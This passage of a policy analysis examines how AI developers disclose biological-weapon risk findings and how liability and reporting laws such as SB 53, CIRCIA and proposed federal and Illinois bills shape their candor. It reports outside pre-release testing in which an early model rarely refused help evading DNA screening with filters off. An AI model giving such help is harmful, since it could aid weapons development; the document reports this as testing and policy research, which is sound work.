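Anthropic has also admitted a serious gap in its safeguards. It let contractors hold 133 million chats with its models while its biological filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. It searched the chats with another model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

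In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026)). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the 154-page report as the industry's first known admission of this kind. It also reports that the researchers had used the models to develop weapons, a stronger claim than Anthropic's quoted wording. Companies deciding how much to publish have reason to worry that their disclosures will be overstated in this way.

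### OpenAI and the outside testers

OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models, released on November 17, as High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Under OpenAI's safety framework, a High model could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The next level up is Critical, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for each level.

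Some of OpenAI's newer tests measure research ability rather than knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, and another in which it runs as much as it can of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. OpenAI labels these tests exploratory, so a strong result apparently wouldn't by itself move a model to a higher level.

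The nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and published its own account, the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the external filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

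Outside testers don't always have full control over how their findings are reported. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, drafted a summary of its results, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. The summary covered the model's ability to speed up AI research, not biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also names Frontier Design as an outside evaluator. Frontier Design ran the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1, and other organizations helped build Anthropic's biological tests, but Anthropic published no outside verdict on whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2.

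### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Epoch AI, a research organization, compared the biological tests that three developers described in their model documents. Automatically graded question sets made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Scores on these sets are easy to compare across companies. Epoch AI found that developers usually published too little about their other kinds of test for readers to interpret the results.

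Google published an unfavorable finding in August 2025, when it said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge to reach an early-warning level for weapons of mass destruction. Three months later, it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the full danger level.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one the following month. The card showed the model scoring well above human experts on virology questions. But xAI's rule for releasing a model depended on how often it answered dangerous requests, which had to be less than one time in 20. Under a rule like that, a developer never has to decide how dangerous the model would be if its refusals failed.

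Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 mentioned tests for chemical and biological risk but gave no scores. The documents from these three companies are at least about a year older than the latest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they can't show how the five companies compare today.

### Why publish findings that could be used in court?

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed all of this without use protection, which is evidence against the simple claim that fear of lawsuits keeps developers silent. Legal duties can't fully explain the disclosures, because Anthropic was already publishing at length about its biological safeguards in May 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

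However, developers tend to publish findings alongside a remedy. Anthropic announces that a model may have reached CB-1 and lists the filters, access controls and security measures it has adopted in response. SecureBio described the missing refusals after OpenAI had restored them. Such a record could help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. Candor is riskier when a company has a serious finding and no safeguard ready, especially if staff are already using the model. There is no clear public example of a developer disclosing a finding at that stage.

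Publishing also has commercial benefits. A model that helps biologists do in a day what used to take weeks appeals to drug companies, and Anthropic has built much of its reputation on being open about danger. A smaller developer with a different reputation might gain less from the same admission.

Developers also leave things out. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is an internal document with proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement" removed. Early, alarming results are likely to appear in preliminary analyses. SB 53 now limits the grounds for redacting the reports it requires, and those grounds do not include unfinished analysis.

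Developers may also skip whole tests. Anthropic says it may not run its most demanding ones, such as uplift trials, on models that don't push the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its conclusion. That is a sensible way to save money if the company correctly identifies those models.

### Hedged promises to tell governments

Companies make firmer statements about their models than about what they will tell officials. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks that 12 AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It adapts 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

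Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't entirely due to impossible standards. In risk governance, which includes transparency, the median was 20%, and a company that combined the best practices would have scored 75%.

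The study found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about major decisions, such as whether to pause development. Promises to inform governments are often hedged in the same way. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information with the authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and if sharing would help make AI safer. A company that believes its safeguards work could tell officials nothing and still keep that promise. xAI listed contacting law enforcement among the steps it might take against an imminent threat. Anthropic's 2025 policy more firmly promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic protections, but it didn't specify how much the notice had to contain.

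Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and they acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective. A company with a vague framework may still brief officials fully, and technical uncertainty is a legitimate reason to keep some discretion. But California's fines for breaking a published framework now give companies a legal reason to be vague too, because a commitment to "consider" something is hard to violate. The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

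### The first year of SB 53

Before the act passed, a group of experts advising Governor Newsom found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). It is too early to say whether the act has made developers more open with the state. California has published no figures on the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and its 2027 digest of incidents may not even give the number of reports received.

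The best-known complaint under the act concerns hacking rather than biology. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that this rating required additional safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI said in its defense that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were needed only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The Attorney General is not publicly known to have sued any developer under the act.

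Outsiders can't tell whether every large developer has filed its summaries, how long they are, or whether any mentions a biological finding. These filings matter most for models that a company uses but hasn't released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes notes on unreleased models, so the public can see part of what the company might tell the state. If a developer publishes nothing similar, its confidential summary may be the only account of these models anyone outside the company receives.

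California officials could check some of the summaries against published test results without any new powers. The results a developer publishes when it releases a model may come from tests done months earlier, while staff were already using the model. If a system card in November reports that the model did well in an exercise in September, the summary covering September should mention it. A large gap between the two would suggest that the company was less frank in confidence than in public. There is no sign so far that the state has made this comparison.

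### Safety records in lawsuits against AI developers

Plaintiffs have begun to use AI companies' safety records, mostly in suits over suicides and violence linked to chatbots. Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the company's moderation software had flagged 377 of the teenager's messages for self-harm content. In October the family amended the complaint to argue that OpenAI had loosened its rules on conversations about suicide, citing successive versions of the company's published guidelines for how its models should behave. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

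Openness exposes a developer to legal risk even before discovery, because plaintiffs can take the facts for a complaint from its public documents. The victims of a biological attack could use a system card this way.

The Raine suit didn't stop OpenAI from publishing uncomfortable figures. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Here too the company presented a remedy with the bad news, publishing evidence that its newer model handled such conversations better.

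A case in Canada shows the risk of not telling the authorities. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June. Employees had reportedly discussed contacting the police, but the company decided the case didn't meet its threshold for doing so. Victims' families have since sued, and the internal discussion is valuable evidence for them because the company didn't alert the police.

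Many internal records never become public, because companies settle or judges keep the files sealed. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits over harm to young users, including one brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide. Because of the settlements, the public will not learn from a trial what the companies' safety staff wrote.

There is little evidence that the lawsuits have changed how AI developers keep records. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's case against the company that he sent some directors a 52-page memo about the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a disappearing email. But Sutskever feared a leak, not a subpoena, and the memo was about Altman's conduct rather than test results. The clearest allegations that lawyers shaped safety research at an AI developer concern Meta's work on children. No public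 document or testimony shows lawyers telling a biology team to write less, but such advice can stay hidden for years. General Motors' list of words to avoid, for example, became public more than six years after the training session.

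## Which laws and bills stop a report being used against its author?

A plaintiff can quote an AI developer's system card in a lawsuit, and a plaintiff in California can probably obtain the developer's confidential summaries too. Two federal laws give more protection to companies that tell the federal government about cyber threats, and one of them keeps those companies' reports out of court. A House bill would give AI developers much the same protection.

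### Two models from cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers companies that voluntarily share technical details of cyber threats, such as signs of a particular piece of malware. The act exempts this information from public-records requests, preserves any privilege, and stops governments from using it to regulate a company's lawful activities. Nobody can sue a company for sharing information in line with the act. But these protections don't stop a court from ordering the company to produce its own copy in a suit about something else, such as a data breach.

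Even this protection may not last. Congress gave the act a ten-year life, and it expired on September 30, 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that companies might share less without it. A funding law revived the act on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). It then lapsed again for a few days (CNAS, *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, 2026). On February 3 President Trump signed a renewal through September that also covered the first gap retroactively (Mondaq, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What*). A stopgap funding bill later moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

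Thirty-five business groups have asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law in the annual defense bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that only the House version of the bill contains one. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long extension to come with limits on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose past work he considers a threat to free speech.

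These accounts of the lapses contain warnings but don't count what companies shared, so they can't show how much companies' willingness to share depends on legal protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says that the repeated lapses make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the act. An AI developer would have more reason to worry about this, since a lawsuit over a biological attack might come years after the report.

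The second law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), is a closer model for AI because it makes reporting compulsory. Once its rule takes effect, covered operators of critical infrastructure will have to tell CISA about serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and about ransom payments within 24.

CIRCIA limits how a company's report can be used against it. Under the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, nobody may obtain the report through discovery or use it as evidence in any court or regulatory proceeding. The same rule covers drafts and other records that the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report, but its other records remain open to discovery. Governments also may not use information about an incident that they got solely from a company's report to regulate or punish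 that company, unless the regulator lets companies file with CISA instead of reporting to it separately.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies* notes that, despite these protections, the company can still be liable for the incident itself, and a regulator with an independent basis for a case can still bring one.

A company that expects to be found out does better to report first, because it can lose some of the protection by staying silent. If CISA suspects an unreported incident, it first asks the company for information, and the answer gets the same protection as a report. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena. Under the U.S. Code, it may then pass what it obtains to prosecutors or regulators, who can use it against the company. The section on companies that fail to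 report sets no fine, but a court can punish a company for defying the subpoena.

Nobody has been able to test this arrangement, because the rule isn't finished. CISA proposed it in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to complete it. The final version went to the White House on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report.

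The analogy with AI is also imperfect, because a company that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim of someone else's crime, whereas an AI developer reports a danger in its own product. People the product later harms therefore have a stronger claim to see what the developer wrote.

### An early proposal for AI

Researchers suggested similar protection for AI developers before any of the current reporting laws took effect. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers report safety information to governments, one another and independent experts. The biological results they list include how much a model improves on methods that don't use AI, which is close to a measure of uplift. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal partly reflects a developer's view.

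They identified both problems from the worked example. Disclosure could increase a developer's legal exposure, and a duty to disclose test results might discourage rigorous testing. To address the first, they recommended safe harbors protecting companies from "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework", modeled on those in environmental and financial regulation. They paired these with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggested that approved auditors could help detect it.

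Kolt and colleagues describe the safe harbor in only two sentences, which don't specify how far it would go. It might only stop people from suing a company for having filed a report, as the 2015 act does, or it might keep the report out of every lawsuit, as CIRCIA does. The difference matters a great deal to a developer, whose main fear is being sued over an attack and having the report used as evidence. The legal models they chose also have mixed records. EPA's penalty discounts mostly drew reports of minor violations, and protected banks file too many reports.

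### What the AI Incident Reporting Act would require

The fullest protection proposed for AI reports is in H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027.

The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to decide, within 180 days, which models and developers it covers. A covered developer would have to report within seven days of the date it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something on a specified list has happened. The list includes a model having capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate the development, acquisition or use of a biological weapon, by giving uplift to people who would otherwise lack those capabilities. The uplift must be great enough to pose a serious risk to national security or public safety.

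A developer would therefore have to report a biological capability finding even if nobody had misused the model. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a test result isn't an incident, and the developer can report the finding later in a periodic summary. In the March example, California would receive its summary on March 31. Moran's bill would require the report by March 12, a week after the biologist's memo, if the company accepted the biologist's conclusion.

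The bill also covers some near misses. If a user got past the filters and obtained real help with a weapon, and only the user's lack of skill prevented serious harm, the developer would have to report it.

A minimal filing would be harder to defend than in California. The report would have to contain a "detailed description", including when the developer learned of the capability, which safeguards failed and the implications for public safety, as far as the developer knows. The developer could file before it had all the facts and add to the report later. The Secretary could demand the developer's records, question its staff under oath and order it to supply anything it had left out. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $2 million, and each day it continued would count as a separate violation.

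In exchange, the developer would get four kinds of protection:

- The report would be exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws.
- Submitting information would not waive any privilege, so a developer could attach its lawyer's memo without losing the right to withhold it from plaintiffs.
- Nobody could obtain the report through discovery or use it as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer.
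- No government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, subject to some large exceptions.

This is close to the combination that produced a frank report in the worked example, which also assumed a penalty of $2 million a day. The example depended on officials having a 10% chance of detecting a vague report and on the penalty running for 90 days. The bill guarantees neither, but the power to inspect test records would make detection more likely.

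The Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* emphasizes accountability and the government's need for information. It mentions protecting sensitive information and supporting good-faith reporting, but not the bill's ban on using reports in court. Moran has not presented the bill as a way to make developers more candid.

### Which documents the ban would cover

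Moran's bill takes its "sole purpose" test from CIRCIA. Besides the report itself, the ban covers only communications and materials that the developer created solely to prepare or submit it. In the March example, it would cover the lawyer's draft and the final report, but not the red team's log or the biologist's memo, which had other purposes.

The test could make the company's internal memos less frank. Suppose the lawyer asks the biologist for a blunt four-page analysis to use in the report. The analysis is protected as long as it has no other purpose, so it would fail the test if the biologist also wrote it to help executives decide whether to release the model. A cautious lawyer might therefore keep the frankest analysis in a separate file and tell the biologist to put less in ordinary memos. The government would receive a better report, but the executives might get a worse one. Similarly,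 in the breach investigations that Schwarcz and colleagues studied, lawyers restricted who could hear the findings.

The ban in Moran's bill also applies only to cases "against the covered model developer that submitted the report". CIRCIA's ban has no such limit. Victims who sued a business that had built a service on the model might therefore be able to demand the report from the developer, which would be a third party to the case. They couldn't use the report against the developer, but they would learn what evidence to ask for if they later sued it. The ban might also not protect executives whom investors sued personally.

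The ban may be too broad, because it could protect a company that lies in its report. It applies in criminal cases, except those enforcing the bill's own requirements. Prosecutors might want to charge the company under section 1001, the general law against false statements to the federal government. Read literally, the bill would stop them from showing the jury the false report, because section 1001 is a different law. They could still prosecute the employee who wrote it, and the Secretary could probably fine the company for failing to describe the finding accurately. Congress may not have intended to protect companies in this way, and a sentence excluding deliberate falsehoods would fix the problem.

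The developer couldn't use the report in its own defense either. The Census Act lets a business consent to the use of its confidential reports as evidence, but Moran's bill has no such exception. A developer accused of hiding a danger would have to prove in some other way that it had warned the Commerce Department within a week.

### What the government could still do with a report

The U.S. House of Representatives heavily qualified the ban on regulatory use. None of the protections would limit a federal agency's use of the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. A serious biological finding by definition identifies such a risk, so the Commerce Department could argue that restricting the model would help prevent it. The wording favors that argument because the permission overrides the ban.

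The bill doesn't give the department power to suspend a model. Officials could base a suspension on the facts in the report, but they would need another source of authority, such as the export controls that the department used against Anthropic in June 2026 or the emergency orders proposed in the FRONTIER Act.

A small chance of having a model suspended for a month could outweigh everything the bill offers. The company with $10 billion in annual sales makes about $27 million a day. If all of those sales depended on one model, a frank report that raised the chance of a 30-day suspension by 5 percentage points would cost the company about $41 million in expected sales, compared with the $18 million that vagueness cost in the worked example. The company would be tempted to stay vague even if no plaintiff could ever see the report.

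Congress could hardly remove this exception, since the reason for requiring the reports is to let the government act on them. But it could narrow the exception, for example by requiring officials, before they restrict a model, to confirm a finding with their own tests or to give the developer time to install a safeguard.

The Secretary would also have to inform ten congressional leaders, including the Speaker of the House and the chairs of both intelligence committees, within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill extends its restrictions to other agencies that receive the information, but that provision doesn't mention members of Congress.

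States would have less freedom than federal agencies to use a report. The exception for preventing risks refers to "the Secretary or any other agency", and the bill takes its definition of an agency from a federal statute that covers only federal bodies. A state attorney general who somehow obtained a report could not use the exception.

The state ban might also cover information that a state obtained separately. CIRCIA restricts only information that a government obtained "solely" through a report, and Moran's bill omits that word. A developer could send a finding to the Commerce Department, include it in its summary for California, and then argue that California can't use it. The argument would probably fail against a fine, because the bill preserves liability proved with independently obtained information. It would have a better chance against other kinds of regulation.

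### Could a developer avoid believing it?

The seven-day deadline depends on what the developer knows or reasonably believes. A developer that never runs an uplift trial may have neither knowledge nor belief, and the bill doesn't require it to test. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts this incentive not to test, though the protection would weaken it by making a bad result less risky to report.

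A developer could also run the test and avoid drawing a conclusion. If the result fell just short of statistical significance, as in the uplift trial described earlier, the developer could call it inconclusive, order a larger trial and say that it had not yet formed a belief. That might be good science, but it would also delay the report by months.

The chemical law is stricter on this point, because the company's own opinion matters less than what its information reasonably supports. Moran's bill partly makes up for the difference with the word "could", since a developer need only believe that its model has capabilities that could give dangerous uplift, not that it does. Anthropic would have difficulty denying that it held such a belief, because it treats its latest models as able to help make known biological weapons without being certain that they can. A developer that had avoided making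 any such judgment would find it easier to deny.

The Secretary could remove much of this uncertainty. The bill requires regulations to describe clearly, as far as practicable, what developers must report, and it lets the Secretary add new reporting triggers. For example, a rule could require a report whenever a trial's best estimate of uplift exceeded 10 percentage points, regardless of what the company thought of the estimate. The trial above would have to be reported under that rule because its estimate was 15 points.

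### The other American texts

Neither the FRONTIER Act's section on developers' reports nor California's SB 53 contains anything comparable. New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's scheme, and the one protection it is known to give reports is also an exemption from public-records requests.

| Law or bill | Exempt from records requests? | Privilege preserved? | Barred from discovery and evidence? | Limits on use by regulators? |
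|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 cybersecurity act | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CIRCIA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in cases against the developer | Yes, with a broad exception for preventing risks |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), developers' reports | No express exemption | No | No | No |
| SB 53, internal-use summaries | Yes | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | None known | None known | None known |

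The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create more documents that a plaintiff could use. It would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its safety framework. The auditor would have to describe any material departures from the framework and the reasons for them. The developer would publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. It would keep the full report, which families suing over an attack would request, for as long as it offered any frontier model, plus five years.

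These differences matter even if Moran's bill passes, because it would protect only reports filed under it. A California developer would send one account of its finding to the Commerce Department and another to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Plaintiffs couldn't get the federal report from the developer, but they could ask for the state one. The developer's lawyers might then recommend a detailed federal report and a bland state summary, leaving California worse informed than it is now. Congress could prevent this by extending the protection to any state-required report on the same finding.

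### What would victims lose?

People injured in an attack could reasonably object to this, because the report might be the clearest evidence of what the developer's executives knew. A jury might also learn more from three plain pages addressed to the government than from 400 pages of test logs. Investors would lose evidence too, because the ban covers every kind of civil suit, including suits over differences between a developer's public and confidential accounts.

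The main reply is that the underlying facts would remain available. Moran's bill preserves liability for a dangerous capability when someone can prove it with information obtained independently of the report. CIRCIA states that its protection doesn't affect the discovery of other records. In the March example, the families would still have the log, the memo and the biologist's testimony. Robert Bilott built the case against DuPont from internal documents like these, not from the company's reports to EPA.

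A supporter of the bill could add that the protected report would not exist unless the law required it. If Congress required reports and kept them out of court, victims would have the same evidence as they would without the requirement, and officials would have a better chance of preventing an attack. This argument is weaker in California, where developers already have to write summaries that a plaintiff can request. It is also weaker if the new protection leads companies to move their frank analysis from ordinary memos into the protected reports.

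Both replies assume that the developer wrote the facts down somewhere else and kept them. GM employees took no notes at important safety meetings, and lawyers for breached companies often ask for no written report. If an AI developer did the same, its protected filing could be the only frank account of the finding, and the families would have to rely on what its scientists remembered. Moran's bill would let the Secretary inspect a developer's records but doesn't expressly require the developer to keep them. Companies normally have to preserve relevant documents once they expect a lawsuit, but an attack might come years after the test. By then, the developer might have lawfully deleted the log on its routine schedule.

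## Could liability relief or outside checks make reports more candid?

Moran's bill would keep a developer's report out of court while leaving the developer liable for the harm itself. Some other proposals would instead free developers from part of their liability for a catastrophe if they publish safety documents or pass a private inspection. The FRONTIER Act would send licensed inspectors into the largest companies so that officials wouldn't have to rely on what a developer chose to write.

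### The Illinois shield

The broadest liability shield is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444. It covers "critical harms", which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a weapon, such as a biological one, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a person. A developer would not be liable if:

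- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly
- it published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model
- it published a transparency report at release, summarizing the results of its risk assessments

Oddly, the threshold would still let victims sue for negligence over an attack that killed 40 people but not over one that killed 400.

Developers qualify for the shield mostly by publishing. Each developer chooses its own assessments when it writes its protocol, and it may redact trade secrets and proprietary information without explaining the redactions or sending anyone the full text. The bill's ban on false statements covers only a certification that some developers would file with the state's Attorney General, not the transparency report, and it sets no penalty. A plaintiff could argue that a report omitting a bad result was not the summary the bill requires,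 so the shield never applied. But the plaintiff would first have to learn of the result, and a judge might dismiss the case before discovery.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code or by signing a suitable testing agreement with a federal agency. Compliance with a similar law in another state would also count, so a company might qualify for the liability shield through work that SB 53 already requires. A developer could skip the protocol and report if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

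The exclusion for recklessness could make frank records more dangerous for a company. A company is reckless, roughly, if it knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. In the March example, the families could currently win a negligence case with the biologist's memo or by showing that a careful company would have tested more. Under SB 3444 they would need evidence like the memo, because it is hard to prove a company was reckless about a danger it never discovered. A frank record would help the company only if it also showed that the company had dealt with the problem.

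OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, saying it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026)). Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Fortune (2026). By June, OpenAI had changed its position and was arguing against blanket safe harbors for severe harms. The state Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the legislature passes it.

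### Shields for professional tools and certified companies

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a narrower federal liability shield called the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect developers from claims over errors their AI makes when professionals, such as doctors and engineers, use it to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation on the product's known limitations and the ways it can fail, and update it within 30 days of discovering a significant new failure.

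The duty to update encourages candor more directly than anything in the Illinois bill, because a developer that stayed silent about a known flaw could lose its protection. But that protection has little to do with biological weapons, since an attacker is not a professional serving a client. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse on January 3, 2027.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system in which AI developers would earn protection from some lawsuits by passing safety audits. A government commission would license private organizations to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits (private claims for injury or damage) when someone misused its model. It would lose that immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or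 if the private organization withdrew its certificate.

Ball's plan rewards frankness better than SB 3444 does. A company that deceived its auditor could lose the liability shield, and one that skipped an obvious test might be grossly negligent. However, the company would have to be candid with the auditor, and the plan doesn't require the auditor to pass biological findings to the government. The plan also excludes harm from the developer's own use of a model, which is the subject of California's confidential summaries.

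Ball would discourage lax auditing with a collective punishment. If the government revoked an auditor's license for negligence, every company the auditor had certified would lose its protection. Companies would therefore have a reason to avoid auditors known for leniency. But an auditor that discovered its own serious mistake would have a strong reason to hide it, and officials might hesitate to punish several innocent companies.

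Ball's plan is a research proposal, not a bill. The FRONTIER Act uses similar licensed organizations but doesn't offer developers immunity for submitting to them.

### Would a shield remove the reason to look for danger?

In the worked example, a complete liability shield made testing unprofitable because the company no longer expected to pay damages. If a company can qualify for a shield by producing documents, it may put its effort into the documents instead of testing.

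Limiting the liability shield to companies that ran the test would restore the incentive to test. The company would be liable for damages if it skipped the test, so it would again gain $6 million on average by testing, ignoring any legal exposure from its records. But if the test revealed a serious danger, the company would still have much less reason to add a safeguard. The exclusion for recklessness would restore some of the incentive to add one, as long as victims could later prove what the company knew.

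The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, would increase developers' liability instead of reducing it. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes that their models cause, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. A catastrophe would include 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, from a single event or over any 12 months. The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which already carry strict liability. It also argues that victims can't realistically prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence.

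Strict liability could also reduce the legal cost of candor, though the institute doesn't make this argument. If the families don't have to show that executives knew of the danger, a memo proving it helps their case less. In the worked example, the company's records added $35 million in exposure, which made testing a losing choice. If strict liability cut that to $10 million and raised the value of an early warning to $60 million, the company would gain $8 million on average by testing.

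The reduction might be smaller in practice. The institute's bill would leave negligence claims in place, and a frank finding could still help victims prove that the model contributed to the attack. Strict liability by itself also gives a company no reason to tell the government what it has found, because the company could fix the problem quietly.

Some Democrats in Congress also want more liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House member's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

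### The argument for predictable rules

Supporters of a shield reply that lawsuits are a poor way to set safety standards. Ball argues that judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first rules for frontier AI, and that what those rules covered would depend on the facts of whichever cases happened to reach them. Victims' lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. If a small company built a dangerous product on Anthropic's model, Anthropic would be the more attractive defendant even if it was less to blame.

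Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because so many activities depend on telephones that the company can't reasonably pay for every misuse. The comparison is weaker for a biological attack, because a frontier developer, unlike a phone company, tests whether its product helps novices make weapons. The developer can also add safeguards against that specific use.

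Unpredictable liability can also make insurance unaffordable. Ball points to the 1980s, when American vaccine makers, day care providers and towns struggled to buy coverage because insurers couldn't predict what courts would award. Ball says only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines. Insurers are already asking governments to let them exclude AI risks from some policies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle those requests quickly.

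The Future of Life Institute agrees that no insurer could cover the largest AI catastrophes, but sees this as a reason to hold developers responsible. If developers are immune from liability and no public fund compensates victims, the victims bear the loss. The vaccine program pays victims from such a fund, but neither SB 3444 nor Ball's plan would create one.

More predictable liability rules might make companies somewhat more candid, because their lawyers would have less reason to fear that one memo would decide an enormous case. The effect would depend on how precise the rules are. In its June blueprint, OpenAI rejected blanket safe harbors, a position that Khan (2026) calls "a stance rather than a standard" in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A workable law would have to specify how careful a developer must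 be, who may sue, and whether complying with safety rules rules out liability or is only evidence of care.

Ball suggests a compromise in which courts would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would preserve more of the developer's incentive to look for dangers. But the developer's own records would often be the best evidence against the presumption, so its lawyers would still have reason to keep them bland.

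### Inspectors who report to the government

Illinois has chosen outside audits over a liability shield. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires leading developers to hire auditors each year, starting in January 2028. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The auditors check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with a vague framework could pass easily.

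Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would have a harder job because they would judge whether a very large developer's framework was good enough, as well as whether the developer followed it. They could have access to the company's systems, staff and unredacted records. The lead assessor would have to certify that each report was accurate and left out nothing material. Officials would receive the report at the same time as the developer.

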